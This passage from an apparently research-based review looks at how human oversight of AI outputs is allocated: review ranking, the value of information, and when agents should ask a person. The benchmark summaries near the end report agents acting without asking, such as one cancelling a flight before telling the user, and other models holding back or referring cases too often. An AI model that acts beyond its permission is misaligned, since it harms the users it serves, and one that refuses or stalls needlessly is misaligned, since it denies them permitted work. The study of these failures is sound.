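Whether shorter reviews help depends on the estimator. Suppose that halving the time per review lets reviewers check 20% of outputs, but they catch only 60% of the errors in those outputs. With A, the saving rises from 0.8 to 0.96, because the extra reviews also go to outputs with a 40% error rate. With D, it falls from 1.05 to about 0.69, because reviewers now miss errors in outputs that were certain to be wrong and spend the freed time on outputs that are mostly correct.

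### Errors that reviewers can repair

To allow for what a review can achieve, *Risk Is Not Review Value* ranks answers by

$$\frac{\text{chance of error} \times \text{repairability} \times \text{impact}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

To test this, the researchers built a benchmark of 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, and planted errors in half of them. They counted a wrong number as repairable, because the right one was in the source, but not a claim that overstated its scope.

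With time for 144 reviews, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both caught almost as many wrong answers as the budget allowed. But the risk ranking selected about 43 repairable errors, while the full formula selected about 102. However, the formula's selection included none of the overstated claims, and the errors it missed were more serious on average.

The benchmark involved no human reviewers, so it shows how the choice of ranking changes the queue but not how much reviewers would fix. The researchers also set the repairability figures by type of error. When they randomly changed the inputs to those figures by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula still did better in 84% of trials. The chest X-ray experiment in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* used radiologists' answers, and the best ranking again depended on what a review could change.

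### When to check a language-model judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to score several answers to a prompt, then show the user the highest-scoring one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked which of these choices are worth sending to a more reliable judge. The test used 500 prompts with four answers each and allowed checks on a quarter of the prompts. Stored quality scores took the place of live review by the more reliable judge.

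One obvious rule is to check the prompts with the smallest margin, the gap between the two highest scores. Another is to ask the judge for a 95% interval around each score and check the prompts with the widest intervals.

| Rule for choosing prompts | Average quality of the answer shown | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest interval | 0.808 | 26% |
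| Best choice with hindsight | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin did little better than chance, partly because of ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of the prompts at least two answers shared the top score, so the margin was zero and could not rank those prompts against each other.

Landesberg found a second reason in a larger set of 5,000 prompts. The expected gain from a check is the chance that the judge has picked the wrong answer, multiplied by the loss in quality when it has. A 40% chance of error with a loss of 0.05 therefore gives the same expected gain as a 20% chance with a loss of 0.10. When the margin was wide, the judge was right slightly more often, but its mistakes tended to cause larger losses in quality. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a correlation of −0.03 between margin and gain.

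Mistakes were more frequent and more serious on prompts with wider intervals. The fifth of prompts with the widest intervals had 3.6 times the expected gain of the fifth with the narrowest. The intervals were poorly calibrated, since the 95% intervals contained the stored score only 74% of the time, but ranking prompts depends only on the order of the widths. The result held on 150 prompts that Landesberg had set aside, where the rule captured 25% of the attainable gain. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the link between interval width and gain was about half as strong.

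The figure of 26% understates the rule a little, because no score available in advance could match hindsight. Landesberg also proves a limit on any ranking. If the expected gain from a check has a standard deviation of *σ* across prompts, and the budget covers a share *b* of them, no ranking can beat random choice by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{b(1-b)}$$

For estimator A in the review example, *σ* is 3, so at a 10% budget the advantage over random choice can be at most 0.9 per output. A's actual advantage is 0.6. If every review is worth about the same, *σ* is close to zero and an overseer can do about as well by choosing at random.

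### Reviews that improve later decisions

A review can correct the output in front of the reviewer. It also produces a label, a record of whether the output was right, which can change how the overseer treats later outputs. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) covers this second benefit if the signal *y* is the label and the decision is the policy for those later outputs. With *N* of them to come, the net value of reviewing one output is

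$$hp - c + N \times \text{EVSI}(y)$$

Suppose an AI system starts answering a new kind of question. The overseer thinks its error rate is equally likely to be 4% or 24%, so the average is 14%, just below the 15% threshold. A review would avoid an expected loss of 2.8 but cost 3, so it isn't worth doing for the correction alone.

The label can change how the overseer handles later answers of the same kind. There is a 14% chance that the reviewed answer is wrong. If it is, the expected error rate rises to about 21%, and the overseer should review later answers, which saves about 1.23 on each. If the reviewed answer is right, the overseer keeps accepting them. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is therefore 0.14 × 1.23, or about 0.17 per later answer, so the label is worth about 172 over 1,000 later answers.

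Ten labels would be worth about 595, and perfect knowledge of the error rate would be worth 900, so each further label soon adds less. But an overseer who considered only the value of correcting the answer would never review this kind of answer, and so would never find out if the error rate was 24%.

Reviewers may need to label different outputs for learning than they review for correction. If they see only high-scoring outputs, the overseer cannot learn how often the accepted ones are wrong. In Landesberg's data, choosing prompts with small margins also gave a less precise estimate of the judge's overall performance than choosing them at random. The variance was 1.2 times as high when the budget covered a quarter of the prompts, and twice as high when it covered half.

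Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a budget of labels among many tasks without knowing in advance how reliable the AI is on each. In their main example, the tasks are survey questions, and an AI cheaply predicts people's answers. A smaller number of human answers then correct the estimated average for each question.

Let *V* be the variance in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. With *n* human answers, the expected squared error of the corrected average is *V*/*n*, and one more answer reduces it by about *V*/*n*². If the question has importance *w* and each answer costs *c*, the next answer is worth

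$$\frac{wV}{c\,n^2}$$

per unit of cost. The best allocation makes this equal for all questions, which gives each a number of answers proportional to √(*wV*/*c*). A question with four times the unexplained variance gets twice as many. Since the loss is a squared error, every answer has some value, whereas a label in the review example has value only if it can change the policy.

The variances are unknown at the start, so each answer also helps decide which question to sample next. Ye and colleagues estimate *V* from the answers collected so far and add a margin for uncertainty, which keeps the method from undersampling a question that looked easy by chance.

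In a pure simulation with 100 questions, the method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. A second simulation drew repeatedly from stored responses to 68 questions in a real survey. The saving there was at most 4.5%, and the even split was more accurate below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question. With few answers, a yes-or-no question can look settled because the first people happen to agree, so the method shifts to other questions too soon.

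The possible gain over an even split was also smaller in the survey. With 2,000 answers, the error of an even split was only 10% above that of an allocation based on the true variances, compared with 37% in the simulation. An overseer whose tasks are similar in difficulty and importance may find an even split good enough.

Other labels help settle a claim about a whole population, such as whether the share of answers that break a safety policy is below a limit. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing whether to ask an AI, a person, or first one and then the other about each item. A human label collected after the AI's answer adds information only about what is still uncertain. In simulations, the method cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was moderately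 priced, because at very low or very high prices one source alone was nearly as good.

### Reviewing part of an output

An overseer can also send people only part of a long output, as *When Should Humans Step In?* does with the ten aspects of a submission in peer review. The loss is the squared error in predicting the submission's average reviewer score.

Under a linear model, the EVSI of a human judgment on one aspect is

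$$\beta^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_\perp)$$

where *H*⊥ is the part of the human judgment that the AI's assessments cannot predict, and *β* is how strongly that part affects the final score. An aspect can matter a great deal and still not be worth a person's time, if the AI's assessment already tracks what people think. A constant bias in the AI's scores doesn't matter either, because the prediction can correct for it without asking anyone.

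The researchers used 3,408 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR. With assessments from GPT-5-mini alone, predictions of the average reviewer score were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for all ten human judgments without the AI. With two other models, the error using three aspects was within 0.013 points of the error from the full human review. Choosing the aspects where the AI and people were likely to disagree most did clearly worse.

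No reviewer took part in this experiment either. A language model extracted the human judgments from old reviews, and the scores to predict came from the same reviews, which inflates the results. When the researchers took the judgments from one reviewer and the score from the others, judgments on three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI alone and adding all ten judgments. The researchers make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however many aspects they judge.

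The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper, evidence for the claims, originality and significance, so a conference could use a fixed list. It never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews discussed, because an aspect that hardly varies in past data appears to have no value. The researchers recommend that people always judge such aspects. Doing so added one judgment per paper and changed accuracy very little. They also recommend full reviews of a random sample of papers to catch errors in the aspects that only the AI has assessed.

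### Waiting and interruption

Reviews also take time to start. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory for the average wait before a team begins a task:

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1 + k^2}{2} \times m$$

Here *ρ* is the share of time the team is busy, *m* is the average time per task, and *k* is the standard deviation of that time divided by *m*.

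Suppose one task arrives per hour on average and takes a person 30 minutes. The average wait is 15 minutes. With AI drafts, a check takes 10 minutes, but one draft in twenty contains an error that the reviewer misses and the team later spends five hours repairing. The average work per task falls to 25 minutes, but the average wait rises to 70 minutes because tasks that arrive during a long repair have to queue.

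The first factor in the formula is 1 when the team is busy half the time and 9 when it is busy 90% of the time. A minute spent on one review delays more tasks when the queue is longer. Bartolucci and Vivo show that when reviewers are busy, those who minimise total delay should raise their review threshold and check even risky drafts less thoroughly. This result is theoretical, and they did not observe any reviewers.

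*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that can question the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question per period. Every unfinished task adds a delay penalty, and each search, interruption and answer has its own penalty.

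In this model, ranking questions one at a time can fail. Wang and colleagues give an example with a person who is always available:

- An urgent task costs 4 for each period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records.
- A routine task costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance.
- A minor task costs 0.5 per period, and only the person has the answer.

With only the first two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first, which gives an expected total loss of 6.10 instead of 6.14. Adding the minor task makes it better to answer the routine question first, for a loss of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because the urgent agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime and free the person for the minor task. No score based on each task alone can produce both orders.

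Their method instead calculates, for each pair of tasks, the extra loss from sharing one person rather than having one each. If both tasks can only wait for the person, the extra loss is the smaller of their losses per unit of delay, multiplied by the average wait for the person to become available. If those losses are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the extra loss is 2.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Compared with a version that ignored the other agents, its cost was only 1.1% lower on average, but in larger simulations the reduction rose to 12% with 48 tasks.

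Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11% over the version that ignored the other agents. The standard deviation across the ten sets of tasks was 27 percentage points, so the average is uncertain. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, the two versions cost the same. The model also assumes that the person's availability in one period is independent of their availability in the next, whereas people often answer several questions in one sitting.

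## How well do language models decide when to ask a person?

So far, an overseer has decided which outputs people check. A language model acting as an agent, for example by booking travel or handling refunds, often makes this decision itself, because nobody checks the actions it takes without asking. To decide well, it needs a good estimate of its chance of being wrong, and it has to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of an interruption. It also has to judge whether the person's answer could change what it does.

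### How sure a model has to be before it acts

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how sure eight models have to be before they act alone. In their cost model, a language model makes a yes-or-no prediction, then either acts on it or passes the case to a person. With *p* as the chance that the prediction is right, *h* as the loss from an error and *c* as the cost of passing the case on, acting is better when

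$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{h}$$

At the base costs of 3 and 20, the review threshold means that a model should act alone when it is more than 85% likely to be right. DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a larger constant bias in a model's estimate of *p* leads to a higher expected cost.

The cases came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. Each case included a hint about the accuracy of a simple prediction, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to pass the case on.

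All eight models passed fewer cases to a person when the hint gave a higher accuracy. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's choices to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would pass on half of its cases. The last column below gives the costs for which that threshold would be right under the formula.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of asking |
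|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would refer most cases to a person even if its predictions were certain to be right. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because nobody had told the models how bad an error or a question would be. Mistral Small's threshold happens to suit the base example. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a threshold that implies an error is 11 times as bad as a question to one that implies it is about twice as bad. The larger model had the higher threshold in the Qwen family but the lower one in the GPT-5 family, so size did not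 reliably predict the threshold.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and recorded how often the model passed cases on. They then found the stated accuracy at which it had passed cases on equally often, and took that as its self-estimate. The self-estimate exceeded actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

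GPT-5-mini's self-estimate was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but in single conditions it was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. These figures are indirect because they depend on the assumption that an equally sure model passes as many cases to a person with a hint as without one. Some models' choices also did not change steadily with the stated accuracy, which makes the lookup less precise.

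### Cost prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds of two models. They told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and counted how often each model made the better choice.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
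| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length before choosing. With reasoning alone, its predictions improved, but it referred fewer cases to a person and so acted on its own too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because even its lowest reasoning setting allows some reasoning. The conditions with more reasoning used 50 cases each instead of 250, so those figures are less certain.

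Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, or training it further on examples, worked much better. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. After training, the model made the right choice at least 98.3% of the time in every test, across six cost ratios and several ways of stating the costs. It made no mistakes on the film ratings, which were not in the training examples.

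However, the hint gave the fine-tuned model the accuracy for each case. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error is 50 times as bad as asking, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to ask. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is only 75%, so the model nearly always acted, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. It had learned to apply the threshold but not to judge its own accuracy, so a developer would still have to supply *p* from an uncertainty estimator.

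### Calculating the value of a question

The cost model above assumes that asking settles the matter. In practice, an agent can often choose between questions, and an answer may settle only part of what it needs to know. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, give an algorithm for this choice:

1. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
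2. It proposes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the chance of each reply.
4. For each reply, it revises the probabilities and finds the action with the highest expected utility. It then averages these utilities over the replies.
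5. It subtracts the expected utility of the best action available now, and then the cost of asking.
6. If the best question has a result above 0, the agent asks it and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it acts. It also acts once it reaches a limit on the number of questions.

Step 5 gives the expected value of sample information (EVSI) of the reply, minus the cost of getting it.

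Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a user wants the morning flight and a 40% chance that the user wants the evening one. The right booking has a utility of 10 and the wrong one 0, so booking the morning flight now has an expected utility of 6. Asking which flight the user wants would raise this to 10, a gain of 4. The agent could instead ask whether the user has a lunch meeting. If half of the people who want the morning flight have a lunch meeting, and nobody else does, the gain is only 1. Asking about seats gains nothing, because no answer would change which flight the agent books. If asking a question lowers utility by 2, the only question worth asking is which flight the user wants.

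Dong and colleagues tested the algorithm with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or one of 15 diseases for 10. In the second task, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five earlier choices. In the third, it shopped online based on requests the researchers had made vague. The alternatives were to act at once, to ask a fixed number of questions, to let the model ask whenever it was unsure, or to ask until its stated confidence passed a cut-off. The table compares the algorithm with whichever alternative and setting turned out best in each row.

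| Task and cost per question | GPT-4.1, algorithm | GPT-4.1, best alternative | Gemini 2.5 Flash, algorithm | Gemini 2.5 Flash, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Twenty Questions, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
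| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The algorithm was ahead in seven of the twelve comparisons, tied in two and slightly behind in three. This is a good result, because the best alternative varied between comparisons and a developer would have had to find it by trial and error. For shopping with GPT-4.1 at the higher cost, the best policy was to ask nothing.

Two games with the same penalty per question show where the advantage comes from. In the diagnosis game, the agent kept asking after its confidence reached 90%, because 10 points were at stake, and changed its answer from irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong, to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions at only 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% cut-off would have given the wrong diagnosis and asked nine more questions about the animal.

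The algorithm did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In a separate test with Gemini on Twenty Questions, it led the best alternative by 1.36 points with a penalty of 0.05 per question but trailed by 0.90 with a penalty of 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The algorithm asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, so with accurate probabilities it would do at least as well, on average, as asking nothing. Gemini's estimates of the answers' value were therefore probably too high. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were highest.

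### Combining signals in content moderation

A developer can train a separate predictor of a model's errors instead of relying on the model's own reports. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Performance Predictors* for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule. Their predictor combines the model's probabilities for the possible answers with its stated confidence. It also uses two special answers that the model can give, one for missing evidence and one for a case that the rules do not cover. These answers also help with routing, since a case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer, while a case that the rules do not cover points to a rule that needs rewriting.

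A linear model turns the signals into a probability that the moderation decision is right. The developer picks the cut-off with the lowest combined cost of errors and reviews on validation cases. The researchers tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.2 11B. They used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

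The predictor separated right from wrong decisions on the texts better than any single signal. For GPT-4o mini, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and the number of decisions sent to review fell from 331 to 148. Results on the videos were mixed, with AUROC falling from 0.75 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident without improving their calibration, so the researchers left it out. Reasoning did help in DiSorbo and Ju's tests, but in those tests a model could read its accuracy from the hint.

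The researchers report that the predictor cut the cost for GPT-4o mini from $132 to $38, but these figures are not totals. Their formula is

$$C = h\,M + (c-h)\,F + c\,U$$

where *M* is the number of missed errors, *F* the number of errors that reviewers catch and *U* the number of unnecessary reviews. Catching an error reduces *M* by one, which already saves *h*, and the middle term then subtracts *h* again. The formula therefore credits each caught error twice.

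The actual total can be calculated from the published figures. Accepting every decision results in 135 errors and costs $127, or about $0.94 per error. A review costs 64% as much, about $0.60, so the 148 reviews cost about $89. For the formula to give $38, reviewers must have caught about 95 errors and missed about 40. Adding the cost of the missed errors to the cost of the reviews gives about $127, the same as accepting everything. At these prices, a review is worth its cost only if the chance of error is above 64%, and about 64% of the reviewed decisions were wrong.

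The predictor was still much better than the best single signal, which had a total cost of about $229 by the same calculation. If errors cost twice as much as assumed, using the predictor would cost $165, compared with $254 for accepting everything.

In an extended version of the paper, Bachar and colleagues recalculate the costs for other review prices while sending the same decisions to review. The cost should therefore rise steadily with the price of a review. But the published figure for GPT-4o mini falls from 78 to 38 before rising to 178, so the recalculation cannot show how far the savings depend on the assumed costs.

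### Checking a stored memory before acting

Some agents keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's address, and these can go out of date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that the need to check a memory depends on how the agent will use it. An agent might reasonably send printed documents to an address saved sixty days ago without asking, but confirm the same address before sending something valuable.

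Wang and colleagues prove that a planner will never choose a check that costs money if it scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of the planned action. Suppose an agent plans to send a parcel, there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, and sending the parcel to a wrong address loses 200. The expected loss is 20. A perfect check has a 10% chance of revealing a loss of 200 and a 90% chance of revealing a loss of 0, so the average is still 20. A planner that assumes the agent will send the parcel whatever the check reveals therefore calculates no benefit from the check and scores it at minus its cost.

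The check has value because its result can change what the agent does. If declining to send the parcel carries a loss of 15, an agent that cannot check should decline. With a perfect check, it sends the parcel in the 90% of cases where the address is right and declines in the rest, so its expected loss falls from 15 to 1.5. The check is therefore worth up to 13.5.

Checks are often imperfect, and higher stakes do not always make an imperfect check more worthwhile. Suppose a check subtracts 1 from the payoff and gives the right answer 90% of the time, with the other figures unchanged.

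| Loss from sending the parcel to a wrong address | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 41 | Send the parcel without checking |
| Between about 41 and 1,130 | Check, then send it only if the check confirms the address |
| Above about 1,130 | Decline without checking |

An address confirmed by a check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. When the possible loss is large enough, that risk makes the gain from checking too small to justify the check.

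Wang and colleagues built a system that works out which memories an AI agent's action depends on, estimates the chance that each is wrong, and chooses checks by their value. They tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that did not adapt to earlier results. Both versions let every safe action through, sometimes after a check, and neither let a harmful one through because a memory was wrong. The agent still did harm in 7.0% of all runs, mostly by misunderstanding the task.

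The system evaluates one check at a time. If no single check is worth making, it looks for two that are worth making together. Without this second step, it let through only 17% of safe actions, because one check was often not enough to change the decision.

The main test used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The saving was larger with Qwen3.5-27B (42.3%) and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (58.9%), although the DeepSeek agent completed fewer actions. In AppWorld, another simulated environment, a simpler version of the system saved 21.3% but finished slightly fewer tasks than the non-adaptive version (28.0% compared with 30.5%). All the checks in these tests were queries to simulated tools. The same calculation would apply to a question for the user, with a higher penalty for asking.

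### Measurements on newer models

Many of the models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Two benchmarks from the second half of the year cover newer models and measure whether agents stop or ask at the right times, but they do not assign penalties to errors or questions.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflict between two records, and the agent should refuse it or ask for clarification. The models were six GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, and GPT-OSS-120B.

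The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 agents scored below 50%. An agent that always acts or always stops would score 0, and one that chooses at random would score at most 25%. Some agents noticed the problem only after they had acted. One cancelled a flight and found no suitable replacement before telling the user, too late to save the booking. The ability to stop was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so progress on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that an agent has become better at knowing when to ask.

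*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models in October on 156 short scenarios. Each model saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. The table compares their choices with the majority view of three computer science students.

| Model | Acted when most students would not | Held back when most students would act |
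|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they acted too freely than in how often they were too cautious. But the students' judgments are a rough standard, because the students were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios and may have been more cautious than the people whose files and money are at stake.

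Agreement with the students is also a poor measure of whether a model responds to the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with them most often, yet in all 12 pairs of scenarios that differed in how serious a mistake would be, it acted equally often in both. When Pochampally excluded pairs in which other details also changed, the share of cases in which the model acted fell by 100 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 76 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol as the stakes rose. A model that weighed the value of asking would also act less often when the stakes were higher, but these figures come from only a few situations.

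When three of the models had a written policy, they applied it with at least 97.3% accuracy. DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model was similarly reliable when it had the accuracy and the costs. In both studies, the models had more trouble when they had to judge for themselves what the user would allow or how likely they were to be wrong.

All ten models also asked less often when they carried out tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model stopped to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when carrying out tasks. An overseer who tests an agent by describing situations to it will therefore probably overestimate how often it will ask at work. Neither benchmark included the strongest models available by December 2026, so a developer who uses one of those would have to measure how often it asks during real tasks.

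## Why can the real benefit fall short of the calculated value?

An estimator's decision value is how much its score would save if the overseer used it optimally. The real benefit can be smaller if the overseer uses the score less well, if the test sample doesn't resemble future outputs, if the stated costs are wrong, or if the scores change meaning once someone acts on them.

### How much of the value people capture

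People often make poor use of good advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors, which found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard. A doctor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with help from an AI that is right 85% of the time has improved, but is still less accurate than the AI alone.

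The same paper measures the shortfall for one task, detecting deepfake videos, using judgments that Groh and co-authors collected from 5,524 people. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the predictions contained only about 30%. These figures assume an ideal decision maker who knows how to interpret the judgments, so constant overconfidence cannot explain the gap. People ignored or overruled much of the information in the predictions.

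Showing people how uncertain the AI is may help a little. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments. In the first, 445 people each made 40 two-way judgments, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some saw no AI prediction, some saw a prediction, and some saw a prediction with its uncertainty. The prediction improved accuracy a great deal. Adding the uncertainty improved it slightly further, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

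The second experiment, with 600 people, compared a needle with a dot plot, with each display showing either a single probability or a whole distribution. The researchers had expected distributions to work better than single probabilities, and dots to show a distribution better than a needle, but they found no meaningful difference.

Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to ensure that the uncertainty scores were good, which nobody can do for new outputs. The task also left little room for the scores to improve decisions. When there are two possible answers and both mistakes are equally bad, someone with no other information should follow any prediction that is more than 50% likely to be right. The scores could therefore help only people who would otherwise have overruled the AI at the wrong times. Of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty scores, 141 were no more accurate than the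 AI.

Confidence scores can help people more when they have useful judgment of their own. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to watch moving dots and name the most common of four colours. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise. The researchers varied how well the confidence separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

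| AI's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Prediction for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula to each group, assuming that a person's own chance of being right is the same on every trial. People are more confident on some trials than on others, so they can sometimes exceed this figure. Participants obtained most of the predicted gain. They also did better with an AI that was right 55% of the time than with more accurate ones whose confidence was less informative.

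These conditions were favourable because participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials and could learn what the confidence meant. An overseer can give reviewers similar practice on outputs with known answers, but this practice goes out of date when the AI system or its scores change.

People may also fail to use information that only the AI has. In the house-price experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, 421 people each guessed the prices of twelve houses, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Guo and co-authors disguised two of the six facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Noise added to the first model's data kept the two about equally accurate.

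The researchers calculated that the first model could reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the second by 2.0 points. The actual reductions were 6.2 and 6.0 points, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Both are larger than the calculated figures because they include corrections of people's own systematic errors. The first model's actual advantage over the second was about 0.3 points, compared with the calculated 2.6.

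Some participants also saw highlights on the facts that gave the model information people lacked. With the first model, the error fell by 6.9 points with the highlights, 5.9 with a standard explanation and 6.0 with no explanation. With the second model, it fell by 5.3 points with the highlights. If the three conditions counted equally in the averages, the second model reduced errors by about 6.3 points on average in the other two conditions, slightly more than the first. The first model's extra information therefore seems to have helped only when it was highlighted.

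To produce the highlights, the researchers first had to collect unaided guesses from other people. They had also designed the task so that people would lack certain knowledge. Finding out what knowledge experienced reviewers lack would be harder.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise the probability to 83%, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calculates.

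But if the AI flags exactly the same patients as the doctor, because both rely on the same scan, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83% and may treat many healthy people. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

The paper separates the value of advice from the harm done by misusing it. When the loss is the squared error of an estimate,

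$$\text{actual gain} = \text{EVSI of the advice} - \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat d - d^*)^2\big]$$

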